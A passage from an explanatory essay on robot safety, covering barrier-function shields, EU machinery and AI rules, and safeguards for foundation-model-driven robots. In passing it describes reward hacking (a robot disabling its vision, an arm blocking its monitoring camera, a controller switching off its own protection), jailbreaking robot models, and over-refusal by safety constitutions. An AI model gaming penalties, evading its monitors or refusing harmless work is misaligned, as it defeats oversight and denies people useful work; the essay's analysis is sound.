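| 0.6 m | 0.2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

If the controller commands 0.8 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, the shield passes the command unchanged. At 0.6 metres, it cuts the same command to 0.2 metres per second. Near the 0.5-metre limit, the remaining margin shrinks by at most 63 per cent every half second, so in theory the arm keeps getting closer to the limit without crossing it.

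With the bare threshold, the arm reaches 0.5 metres from the person at full speed. If it takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels another 0.375 metres and stops 0.125 metres from the person. Designers can correct this by raising the threshold to 0.875 metres, but then the arm cannot work any closer than that. With the barrier function, it can still work at 0.6 metres, though slowly, and moving there from 1.25 metres takes about 1 second instead of 0.43.

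When the person moves too, the shield subtracts their approach speed from the limit. If somebody 1 metre away walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the limit becomes 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the arm has to retreat at 0.6 metres per second. The separation distances for collaborative arms address the same danger, but they are based on a walking speed assumed in advance, and the arm stops early. Retreating requires less floor space, but the arm needs free space to retreat into.

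The shield is still a static safety barrier because nothing the controller learns can change *α* or *d*ₘᵢₙ. The permitted speed varies only with the measured distance.

### What the guarantee depends on

If the condition holds at every moment, the arm provably never crosses the limit. But a real arm satisfies the condition only if its brakes, sensors and model are good enough.

The brakes have to slow the arm as quickly as the limit falls. In the example, the required deceleration is *α* times the speed, or 3 metres per second squared at 1.5 metres per second, which is less than the 5 the arm can manage. With *α* = 4, the required deceleration would be 6, and the arm would overshoot. An unexpectedly heavy load could also make the arm overshoot by halving its maximum deceleration to 2.5.

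Singletary compared two kinds of barrier function on a six-joint arm. The simpler kind used only speeds and was safe only for suitable values of *α*. The other also used the arm's kinetic energy and was safe for any value. Both slowed the arm. The part of the task near an obstacle took 5.79 seconds without a barrier, 7.60 to 7.94 seconds with the simpler kind, and 6.86 to 10.07 seconds with the energy-based kind (18 to 74 per cent longer than without a barrier), depending on how cautious the setting was.

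Sensor errors directly reduce the distance the arm keeps from the person. If the camera places the person 10 centimetres too far away, the arm ends up at 0.4 metres instead of 0.5. Designers can allow for this by adding the largest expected error to *d*ₘᵢₙ. With a new measurement every 10 milliseconds, the arm uses up at most 2 per cent of its margin per cycle. But if the picture freezes for half a second while the shield keeps using the old distance, the arm can use up the whole margin, and a longer freeze takes it past the limit. The shield should therefore stop the arm well before half a second has passed without a new picture.

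The weakest part of a shield is often its model of the machine. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that barrier functions require detailed knowledge of the machine and its surroundings, which makes them hard to adapt to unknown places. Singletary gives a similar reason why engineers have seldom used them outside research. A fence doesn't need this knowledge, and it still works when the software's model of the world is wrong.

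### An arm that protects the head before the hand

Two limits can conflict. If a person's head approaches the arm from one side and their hand from the other, the arm may have no movement that respects both, and the program that searches for one fails. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Maithani, Arab and colleagues, 2025) handles this by ranking the head above the hand.

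Their shield selects the command closest to the ordinary controller's, subject to both limits. The head's limit is strict, but the program can relax the hand's limit by an amount *δ*, with a penalty of *βδ*². Suppose that the head's limit requires the arm to move at 0.3 metres per second towards the hand, while the hand's limit allows only 0.1. The shield sets *δ* to 0.2 and moves the arm at 0.3 metres per second, which puts the hand at risk to protect the head.

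The program also relaxes the hand's limit when there is no conflict, because it weighs *δ* against the loss of speed. Suppose the head is far away, the planned movement towards the hand is 0.5 metres per second and the hand's limit is still 0.1. If both terms have equal weight, the program chooses 0.3 metres per second, three times the limit. The arm slows to 0.104 only if *δ* has about 100 times the weight of the loss of speed. In their simulations, Maithani and colleagues gave the lowest-ranked obstacle 1.25 times the weight of the planned movement, which in this example would allow 0.28 metres per second. The program therefore trades the hand's safety against productivity, like the weighted rules of the hospital robot, and gives strict priority only to the head.

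Maithani and colleagues tried the shield on a Franka Research 3, a real arm with seven joints, while a person beside it moved their head and hand at random. A depth camera located 34 points on the body 60 times a second. They did 40 runs, ten for each of four movements, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The arm consistently avoided the head. It also reacted when the hand approached fast, but a slow approach could end in contact. They consider this ideal for people and robots who work together, since a slow hand may be reaching for an object. That is reasonable for a padded gripper, but they say the hand should get more protection when the arm holds a sharp tool.

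The results leave out the number of collisions and interventions and the task success rate, all of which a factory would need to know. The average distance from the head ranged from 0.59 to 0.81 metres over the 40 runs, but the closest approach can't be worked out from an average. The hand's limit was relaxed in every run, by a peak of 0.2 to 1.0 metres per second. The shield protected the person only from the tip of the arm, so the robot's elbow could still have hit them. In the simulations, obstacles moved at no more than 0.15 metres per second, about a tenth of walking speed.

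The shield used a trained model to find the person in the camera's images, so part of the shield itself was learned. The arm's controller was a hand-written formula. The shield would treat a learned controller's commands the same way, but such a controller might hit the limits far more often than a formula that follows a planned path.

Singletary's thesis includes a harder test in a tight space, using a robot arm that fries fast food. During two of its routines, the arm was never more than 11 centimetres from the frame around it. A conventional stop zone of 11 centimetres would have prevented it from working at all. But the arm has to touch some of the objects it must otherwise avoid, so the software switched off the limit for the basket when the arm gripped it, and the limit for the fryer when the arm hung the basket up. The shield therefore depends on the task program to signal when contact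 is allowed. If a learned controller sent that signal, it could switch off its own protection.

### Learning behind a shield

A shield lets a robot learn by trial and error without wrecking itself or hurting somebody, but it also changes what the robot learns. In the earlier example, the limit at 0.6 metres is 0.2 metres per second. Whether the learner commands 1.5 metres per second or 0.2, the shield sends 0.2. Both commands therefore earn the same points, so training does not favour the slower one.

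Training may therefore leave the learner with a habit of commanding full speed near people. Nobody notices while the shield is working. If somebody removes the shield, for example because the robot has gone a year without an accident, the arm covers the 0.6 metres to the person in 0.4 seconds. A good safety record for the learner and shield together gives little information about the learner alone.

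When the shield changes a command, engineers should also store both the learner's command and the corrected one, with a note that the shield intervened. With a control cycle of 10 milliseconds, a command of 1.5 metres per second should move the arm 15 millimetres per cycle, but near a person the shield reduces this to 2 millimetres. If the training data contain only the learner's command, the learner may infer that the arm responds weakly near people.

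They can also deduct points for each correction. If the penalty is one point per metre per second, the learner would lose 1.3 points when the shield cuts a commanded speed of 1.5 to 0.2, and it would soon slow down by itself. If the deduction is too large, the learner may stay so far from people that it no longer does its job. It might also avoid the penalty without behaving more safely. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns points when it sees no mess and learns to disable its own vision. An arm that loses points for corrections could similarly learn to hold a large box in front of the camera that triggers them. This is speculative, but it is a good reason to place the shield's sensors where the arm cannot block them.

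The more often the learner needs correcting, the more reliable the shield has to be. Suppose the shield fails dangerously once in a million hours, the weak end of performance level d, and a daily test finds any fault. If the learner needs correcting ten times an hour, almost every shield failure exposes somebody to danger before the next test. If it needs correcting only once a year, about one fault in 730 coincides with a dangerous command, because a fault lasts half a day on average. The same shield is then several hundred times safer. Reducing corrections is therefore worthwhile even if the shield handles all of them.

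Engineers can measure this dependence without endangering anyone by running the trained controller in a simulator, with the shield set to record violations but not correct them. A simulator is also the safest place to let the controller explore beyond the limits, although Amodei and colleagues expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary because simulators are imperfect. They suggest letting the robot explore freely in the real world only where it could recover from even its worst action, as when a small drone is flying high above the ground.

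### Limits that the robot updates

A fixed limit has to suit the worst case, so it restricts the robot needlessly when the robot could learn that the real case is milder. Shinde and colleagues designed a method for a robot that must push aside unfamiliar objects, for instance in a pantry, without knowing their weight, stability or friction. The threshold is fixed, but the robot learns from its own measurements which actions stay below it.

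The permitted region grows with each measurement. Suppose a robot may tilt a jar by no more than 10 degrees. It pushes the jar at a point 5 centimetres above the shelf, and the jar tilts by 4 degrees. If its designers know that the tilt changes by at most 2 degrees for each centimetre of height, the robot can safely push up to 3 centimetres higher. It does so and measures a tilt of 5 degrees, which allows it to go up another 2.5 centimetres.

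Shinde and colleagues add two conditions for moving to a new state. The robot must be able to get there without leaving the region it considers safe, and it must be able to return to where it started. Without the second condition, it could reach a harmless spot from which every exit is dangerous. Their method also allows for chance events, such as a wheel skidding or an object sliding further than expected, and it limits the probability of a violation but does not rule one out.

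The method needs a safe starting region, a complete view of the robot's state, known probabilities for the result of each action, and the limit on how quickly the danger can change. If the jar's tilt actually changed by 4 degrees per centimetre, the first step could tilt it by 16 degrees. The designers still have to supply fixed numbers, but these describe how the world behaves and are harder to check than a speed limit. Shinde and colleagues tested the method in simulation and demonstrated it on a real arm. Mistakes with pantry objects also do less harm than mistakes with a person's hand.

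Maithani and colleagues propose a different kind of update, in which the weight *β* would depend on the situation. It would rise when a hand moves quickly or the arm holds a sharp tool, and fall when the hand moves slowly and deliberately. They think simple rules may be enough for simple cases and learning could adjust the weight in complex ones. The effectiveness of this context-aware safeguard would be limited by how well the robot judges what the person is doing.

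A cautious design would let such updates tighten the limits but never loosen them beyond a fixed outer value, just as the uncertified camera may only slow a collaborative arm. For example, the robot could raise *d*ₘᵢₙ from 0.5 to 0.8 metres when it recognises a knife, but nothing it learned could lower it below 0.5 metres.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU takes a similar approach in its Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase.

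Additional requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy:

- The control system must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for a year.
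- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

All machines must have a log of safety software versions that covers the five years after each upload. This would help investigators establish which version of a shield was running during an accident. The emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid that kneels before it loses power would seem to meet this requirement better than one that drops.

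The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, says the term covers far more than many engineers would assume. It is therefore unclear whether a neural network that stopped learning before it left the factory counts as self-evolving. Intertek sells advice on such questions, but the uncertainty is real, and it matters because most manufacturers will want to freeze their networks before sale.

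The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, as well as machines with such systems built in. This category would include a camera that uses a self-evolving network to detect people and stop the arm, but not a learned controller that only moves parts between boxes while a conventional shield performs the safety functions. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to keep learning out of the shield.

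### The amendment of 2026

A robot with a learned safety function could also have come under the full high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. To avoid this overlap, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few of the act's provisions apply directly. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

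The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French occupational risk organisation, adds that the general safety requirements remain fully in force and that much will depend on what the Commission writes.

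Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the Machinery Regulation currently has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act, such as data quality requirements. Its example is a hypothetical forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake. The driver stops just in time, but there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

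The criticism is partly right. The Machinery Regulation does not set detailed requirements for training data, and a shield that recognises people is only as reliable as the examples it learned from. But the regulation does require records from software-based safety systems, so the forklift in the example should have some if it was sold after January 2027. These records serve only to prove compliance to an authority that requests them, so a worker or safety representative might never see them. The amendment set the August 2028 date to match the start of the corresponding high-risk rules in the AI Act, so machines would probably have had to wait anyway.

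The amendment also changes what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI system now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience or better performance do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The purpose of a learned controller behind a shield is performance, and whether its failure endangers anyone depends on how well the shield works. A manufacturer with a good shield could therefore argue that the controller is not a safety component, and authorities will have to decide how much evidence about the shield to require.

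### Fixed limits as a legal requirement

The Machinery Regulation largely requires fixed limits rather than replacing them. A "defined task and movement space" is a barrier that someone must set before the robot starts work, and the ban on hazardous changes during learning is close to the definition of a static safety barrier. An arm behind a control barrier function with a fixed *α* and *d*ₘᵢₙ fits these requirements well.

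It is harder to tell whether the regulation allows limits that the robot updates. It bans changes only where they could lead to a hazardous situation, so a robot that learns to keep a greater distance from people should be acceptable, as long as this does not create a new danger. Allowing a robot to learn to come closer would require a strong argument that the change can never be hazardous. The method of Shinde and colleagues bounds the probability of a violation, but an authority might not accept even a small probability, because the regulation refers to changes that "could" lead to harm.

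Defining the task is likely to be harder than defining the movement space. A movement space is a set of coordinates that a shield can enforce many times a second, but a task such as "tidy the workshop" has no coordinates. A robot could stay within its space, speed and force limits and still put a can of solvent next to a heater, so whoever defines the task has to say which objects the robot may handle and where it may put them.

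## Robots directed by foundation models

A robot told to "tidy the workshop" has to connect those words with what its cameras record. Engineers increasingly do this with a foundation model, a very large neural network that developers train on broad data, such as text and pictures from the internet, and then adapt to particular jobs, including running chatbots. In a robot, the model can handle objects and instructions that no programmer planned for, so nobody can list beforehand everything the robot might do.

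### From words and pictures to movements

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three jobs that a foundation model can do in a robot. The model can recognise objects in camera images, including kinds the robot has never encountered. It can also plan by turning a request into a sequence of ready-made skills. For "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen", the sequence might be to go to the kitchen, grab the bottle, return and hand it over. Conventional programs can then carry out each skill.

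In the most integrated designs, the model produces the movements as well. A language model predicts the next token, a small piece of text that the computer stores as a number. Google's RT-2 model treats movements as extra words in the same vocabulary. If designers divide the range from 5 centimetres left to 5 centimetres right into 256 steps of about 0.4 millimetres, one token can specify how far the gripper moves sideways. A few more tokens cover the other directions, the rotation and the grip. The model predicts these tokens from a camera picture and the instruction, the robot makes the movement, and the cycle repeats with a new picture.

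Developers train these models on recordings of robots doing tasks, adjusting the network until its predictions match the recorded movements. Nobody writes a rule about stoves or knives. If the robot keeps soft toys away from the stove, it does so because of patterns in the training data.

### Hazards that speed and force limits do not measure

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints that depend on what things are and what they are for. For example, a robot should not hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leave a blanket on a space heater, or mix bleach with ammonia when asked to clean a kitchen. Kim and colleagues' examples include a soft toy on a hot stove and a knife handed to a person the wrong way.

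Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that when a robot pours hot water, the kettle's tilt, the flow and the arm's path are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. The table works through an illustrative case in which a collaborative arm holds a kettle with its spout 20 centimetres above a person's hand and pours 50 grams of water a second.

| Quantity | Limit | During the accident |
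|---|---|---|
| Position of the arm | Inside the programmed workspace | Inside it |
| Speed of the arm | 250 mm/s | 50 mm/s |
| Load | 3 kg | 2 kg |
| Force on the hand | 140 N if clamped, 280 N for a brief impact | 0 N from the arm, about 0.1 N from the water |

The arm stays within every limit, but those limits apply to mechanical harm, not burns. The water lands at about 2 metres per second, so each second's flow of 50 grams has a kinetic energy of 0.1 joules, far too little to hurt anyone. At 95 degrees Celsius, the same 50 grams would give off about 12,500 joules in cooling to skin temperature.

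A protective stop might not help either, because the arm has to tilt the kettle back to stop the water. If a sensor stopped the arm mid-pour, the kettle would stay tilted and the water would keep running. Separation monitoring could stop the arm before it came near the person, but the robot has to come near people to serve tea.

Sinha and colleagues note that semantic mistakes typically take longer to cause harm than physical ones. In the knife example, the arm can be still when the person grasps the blade. In the soft toy example, the arm may have let go of the toy and moved away minutes before the fire starts. By the time the harm occurs, a barrier that monitors the arm's movement has no unsafe movement to stop.

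### The case for more elaborate barriers

Three papers of 2026 argue that robots of this kind need more than fixed limits. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) focuses on how robots differ from chatbots. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb, whoever asks, but a robot gets requests that are harmless in one room and dangerous in another. Robey says in the University of Pennsylvania's account of the paper, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (GRASP Lab, 2026), that robots could once simply shut down at predefined limits because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. He and his colleagues now want explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information.

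Kim and colleagues put more weight on separation and want every command to pass several specialised checks outside the model. In their view, training a model to be safe improves its usual behaviour but leaves nothing to stop a dangerous command when the training fails. A filter on the motors cannot detect that a knife handover is dangerous, and a language model that can recognise the danger is too slow to prevent a collision. They also reject a single learned safeguard for everything, partly because real-world data contain so few catastrophes to learn from.

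Sinha and colleagues argue that safety should be built into the choice of training data, model design, training, uncertainty estimates, safeguards during operation and hardware, rather than added once the robot works. For example, a robot needs memory so that it does not pick up a jar by a lid it loosened earlier. It also needs suitable sensors, since a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk.

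| | Inside the model | Outside the model | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | Written rules and training on safety data | Checks at several stages | Not enough by themselves |
| Kim and colleagues | Useful, but not to be relied on | Monitors and two gates that no command can bypass | Physical limits remain the last line of defence |
| Sinha and colleagues | Safety built in from the first data onwards | Safeguards as a final, complementary layer | Strong for physical safety, and hardware sets the ceiling |

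All three proposals can work with the fixed limits in place. They differ most on how far to trust the model. Kim and colleagues say the outside check must override the model when they conflict, and that it should not share parameters, training goals or, as far as possible, training data with the model. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether physical and semantic safety will need separate methods or whether one set could cover both. A manufacturer could follow both papers by training the model carefully and still letting the outside check override it.

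Barez, one of Robey's co-authors, goes further in his own article, writing that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a fence stops a robot arm whatever controls it, and Agility's humanoids already work inside a cage. His argument is much stronger for kitchens and hospital wards, where a caged robot would be useless.

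### Written constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language, such as a rule against putting flammable objects on a hot surface. Engineers add these rules to the text the model receives with every task. The model can then check a proposed action against the rules before the robot moves. People can change the rules without retraining the model.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated constitutions automatically from real-world data, because a person writing from memory would miss too many hazards. They also built ASIMOV, a benchmark of 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports. Models using the best generated constitution had an alignment rate, or agreement with the desired answers, of 84.3 per cent,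 higher than models using human-written constitutions or none.

An alignment rate combines two kinds of error, allowing dangerous actions and refusing harmless ones. Suppose a household robot considers 500 actions a day, 5 of them dangerous, and judges 84.3 per cent of each kind correctly. It would allow about four dangerous actions every five days and refuse about 78 harmless ones a day. The real numbers should be lower, because the benchmark concentrates on situations with a safety problem and most household actions are easy to judge. But false refusals matter because an owner whose robot refuses 78 harmless actions a day will look for a way to switch the constitution off, just as workers bypass an interlock that keeps stopping the machine.

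The text of a constitution is as fixed as a speed limit, but a model may apply it inconsistently. A relay opens at the same threshold every time, whereas a model has to classify a particular object as flammable or a particular surface as hot, and its classification may change with the lighting or the wording of the instruction.

### How well models judge physical danger

A later version of the benchmark separates the skills involved. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were current in September 2025. They wrote short scenarios from American emergency-room records, turned others into videos, and generated pictures of objects that a robot with stated limits could or could not handle. Human raters supplied the correct answers, and the researchers dropped items on which the raters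 disagreed too much.

| Task | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury from a written scenario | 319 | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe | 319 | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Judge how a proposed action changes the risk | 319 | 74% correct, top models |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 319 | 66% correct, top models |
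| Find the last moment to intervene, to within half a second | 287 videos | 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow | 164 pictures | Violations in 38.6% at best and 75% at worst |

The models were best at recognising dangers described in words. They were worse at judging the effect of an action, which a robot has to do before every movement. Their accuracy at recognising risks was also lower on video than on text, by 40 per cent for GPT-5 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1.

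The last row is the most surprising. In one example, the instructions say that the robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and the user asks it to point to the items it may lift. The models often pointed to at least one forbidden object. A force sensor in the robot's wrist could enforce the weight limit far more reliably, without identifying the object. There is no such simple substitute for other limits in the test, such as whether an object will twist out of a clamp because its weight is off-centre.

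Jindal and colleagues reduced the errors by giving the models more time to reason before answering, which improved all of them. Additional training on written reasoning about a robot's limits produced models that outperformed all the others. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested and may do considerably better. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, Google released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026 with a further version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic.

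These tests also evaluated only answers, and no robot arm moved. Google's models generated the images and videos and were among those tested, which could have favoured them slightly, although people provided the labels. *ARC* adds that such a benchmark cannot determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

### A gate for plans and a filter for motions

Kim and colleagues put their checks at two points. A decision gate examines a plan before the robot starts, and an action gate examines each motor command while it moves. Suppose that somebody asks a household robot to clear the worktop, and a soft toy is lying there:

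1. The planner proposes to pick up the toy and put it on the nearest free surface, which is the stove.
2. A second language model acts as a judge. It compares the plan with the scene and the written rules, and it reports a high risk.
3. Another program estimates how uncertain the planner is. If several interpretations of the instruction remain plausible, the robot should ask which one the user meant.
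4. The decision gate compares the risk with a threshold. It blocks the plan and requests a new one.
5. The planner proposes the toy box instead, and the gate approves.
6. As the arm moves, the action gate checks every command against limits on joints, speed and distance, and corrects it where necessary.

The sixth step is a conventional shield. The fourth step also uses a threshold, but on a risk that a model estimates instead of a speed that a sensor measures.

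Researchers have built a related system, RoboGuard. According to *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, a protected language model first turns general safety rules into precise specifications for the current scene, for example about the order in which things may happen. A second stage enforces these specifications while the robot carries out its plan. The designers wanted RoboGuard to block unsafe plans without making the robot less useful. The article concludes from this research that checking decisions cannot guarantee physical safety by itself, because a false or manipulated output may pass the check.

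Two gates can also interfere with each other. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with the fixed rule "no hot object near a child" rejects the plan, and the robot freezes with the pan in its gripper. Kim and colleagues would prefer the monitor to mark a region around the child that the pan must not enter. The action gate would then slow the arm, send it to a counter further away and keep the pan 1 metre from the child, rather than the 0.3 metres that would be enough to avoid a collision. The robot would abandon the plan or ask for help only if it could not keep that distance.

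This is better than freezing, and it avoids adding the two gates' restrictions together. But this is a thought experiment, and the 1 metre is an assumed figure. A narrow kitchen may have no route that keeps the robot 1 metre from the child, in which case the robot still needs a safe way to hold or put down the pan. Designers could define a fixed fallback in advance, such as lowering the pan onto the nearest heatproof surface.

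### Limits drawn from the meaning of the scene

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter that turns common-sense rules into geometric limits. In their standard example, a robot arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water.

The system works in four stages:

1. Cameras that measure depth photograph the scene. Software divides the pictures into objects, labels each one from a list of 200 categories, and combines them into a three-dimensional map.
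2. For each object, the system asks a language model how it could interact dangerously with whatever the arm is holding. The model chooses from a fixed menu with 12 spatial relationships, such as "above", "under" and "around". It also decides whether the arm should be cautious near the object and whether it may rotate what it holds.
3. For the cup and the laptop, the answer is "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation". The system converts "above" into a forbidden region that starts at the laptop and extends upwards beyond the arm's reach.
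4. At every time step, a control barrier function checks the commanded movement against this region and against ordinary collision limits, and changes it as little as possible to satisfy both.

The forbidden region is a smooth shape around the object. In the simplest case it is an ellipsoid, and the filter calculates

*g* = (*x*/*a*)² + (*y*/*b*)² + (*z*/*c*)²

Here *x*, *y* and *z* are the distances of the arm's tip from the centre of the shape, and *a*, *b* and *c* are half its width, depth and height. The tip has to stay where *g* is at least 1. Suppose that *a* is 0.2 metres and that *c* is so large that the last term is close to zero. A cup 0.3 metres to the side of the centre gives *g* = 2.25, which is allowed. At 0.1 metres to the side, *g* is 0.25, which is not allowed because the cup would be over the laptop.

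"Caution" lowers *α*, the constant that sets how fast the arm may approach the limit from a given distance. In the earlier example of an arm near a person, when the arm is 0.25 metres from the limit, lowering *α* from 2 to 0.5 per second would reduce the permitted speed from 0.5 to about 0.13 metres per second.

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real seven-joint arm, first with a person steering it remotely and then with learned controllers in a real kitchen. They report that the filter met the semantic constraints in both settings. A conventional filter that only prevents collisions lets the cup cross the laptop, because the air above a laptop is empty. The semantic filter blocks the cup but allows the dry sponge, which a ban on carrying anything over the laptop would also block.

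The mathematical guarantee covers only the constraints on the list. If the language model omits the rule against holding a cup above a laptop, the filter will let the robot carry the cup over the laptop while enforcing every other constraint. The object labels matter just as much, because "cup" does not indicate whether the cup is full and "sponge" does not indicate whether the sponge is dry. A person or another model has to supply that information.

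But this design limits the damage a wrong answer can do, because the language model can add forbidden regions but cannot remove the ordinary collision limits. If it adds an unnecessary region, the arm takes a detour, and if it misses one, the arm is still as safe as with a conventional filter. A similar filter could stop a robot from pouring hot water over a hand, with "hand" and "above" as the constraint, though the map would have to follow the hand as it moved.

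Safe behaviour can depend on the situation as well as on position and object. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a corridor where a robot should drive differently when it is crowded, when it is empty and during an emergency. A fixed speed limit has to be low enough for a crowd, so the robot also moves slowly when the corridor is empty at night. A robot that relaxes the limit in an emergency has to recognise a real one. Relaxing a limit is riskier than adding a forbidden region, because a mistake makes the robot less safe than it would be under the fixed limit.

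### When the safeguard is itself a model

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards for a generalist robot may have to be "safety generalists", able to recognize dangers across the robot's whole range of tasks. Such a safeguard would be more complex than a static barrier and could be nearly as hard to understand as the robot's controller.

A language model that judges a planner's proposals will make mistakes similar to the planner's. Kim and colleagues list shared failures as a limitation of their own proposal, since models from different companies may have learned from much the same data. Suppose that a planner proposes something dangerous once in 100 plans, and that a judge misses one dangerous plan in 10. If their errors are independent, one plan in 1,000 is dangerous and gets through. If the judge fails to recognize many of the same dangers as the planner, and so misses half of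 the dangerous plans, one plan in 200 is dangerous and gets through. A second relay has the same weakness when a power surge can destroy both, but engineers know how to give relays separate power supplies. Kim and colleagues can only call for ways to measure how independent two language models are.

Speed is another problem. Large models generally judged danger best, and they did better with more time to think. If a robot pours boiling water at 50 grams a second, a model that takes two seconds to recognise a hand under the spout lets 100 grams through. Small models that run on the robot respond faster, but Jindal and colleagues found that they usually scored lower. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate should make the robot more cautious while the decision gate is still working, for instance by slowing it down. This is sensible when the robot is carrying a cup, but it helps less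 in the middle of a pour.

A model's judgement of the same kitchen can also change when the supplier installs a new version, and the old test results then no longer fully apply. The household changes too, for example when a baby starts to crawl. People can also persuade a language model to break its rules, as Barez and his colleagues have shown with several AI-controlled robots.

No test can cover every situation such a safeguard may face. Even a perfect score on the 319 written scenarios would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the model errs less than about once in 100 similar scenarios. A robot that makes one safety judgement a minute would have to get fewer than one in 60 million dangerously wrong to reach performance level d. The gap is very large, although the two figures are not strictly comparable, because most judgements are easy and many errors harm nobody.

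A fixed menu like the one Brunke and colleagues use makes testing somewhat easier. If the held object came from the same list of 200 categories, there would be 200 × 200 × 12 = 480,000 combinations of held object, nearby object and relationship. At five seconds each, one person could check them all in about 670 hours. A manufacturer could have the language model fill in this table once, pay people to correct it, and install the result in the robot. The limits would still depend on the objects in the scene, but no language model would choose them while the robot worked. The robot would still need a learned component to recognise the objects, and the table would miss dangers that involve three objects or depend on who is in the room.

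### What a fixed outer limit can do

Barez's conclusion fits these objections better than his remark about cages does. He wants safety layers that work even if the AI is wrong, including zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The action gate of Kim and colleagues has much the same purpose. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which reasoning about safety sits above low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions, which the robot triggers "when needed". If the model decides when they are needed, an error by the model can leave collision avoidance off.

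Zones and brakes would not have prevented the scald, however, because the arm broke no limit on movement. A fixed outer limit against hazards of meaning has to restrict something other than movement. For example, a temperature sensor in the gripper could stop the robot from lifting any vessel hotter than 50 degrees. Designers could also change the objects, which ISO 12100 ranks higher because it comes closer to removing the hazard. A kettle with a spring-loaded spout that opens only while the robot supplies power would close whenever the robot stopped, so standstill would be a safe state again. A knife could have a sheath that the robot cannot remove. An induction hob heats metal pans but not a soft toy, although heat from a recently removed pan could still warm the toy.

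These barriers take little effort to build and test, and nobody can get past them by persuasion. But somebody has to think of each danger first, an objection Amodei and colleagues also raised against hard-coded overrides. Nobody will design a special container for every blueberry, for example. The barriers also prevent useful work. A robot that may not lift hot vessels cannot cook, and one that may not unsheathe a knife cannot chop vegetables.

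Learned safeguards are therefore most convincing when they operate inside a fixed outer limit and can only add restrictions. The fixed limit covers the worst dangers that designers can foresee, and the model catches some of the dangers they did not foresee. A model that catches three dangers in four is too unreliable to be the only barrier, but it is very useful as an additional one, as long as its false refusals are rare enough for people to leave it on.

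This arrangement has two weak points. First, refusing can cause harm, as the example of the robot with the hot pan shows, so designers also need a fixed, tested way to abort each dangerous task. Second, some tasks require actions that a safety limit would forbid. A care robot that serves hot soup, for example, has to bring something dangerous close to a patient. The manufacturer must either make the task physically safer, such as by serving the soup at 50 degrees in a bowl with a lid, or rely on a learned judgement whose failure rate nobody can yet certify.

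Manufacturers could at least postpone that choice by starting with robots that handle no hot liquids, blades or stoves. They could record how often the learned safeguard would have made a wrong decision about these hazards, and lift one restriction at a time. The test crews for Auto GCAS reduced their margin in similar steps, but they could stop as soon as they felt uncomfortable, and the patient with the soup may not be able to stop the robot.
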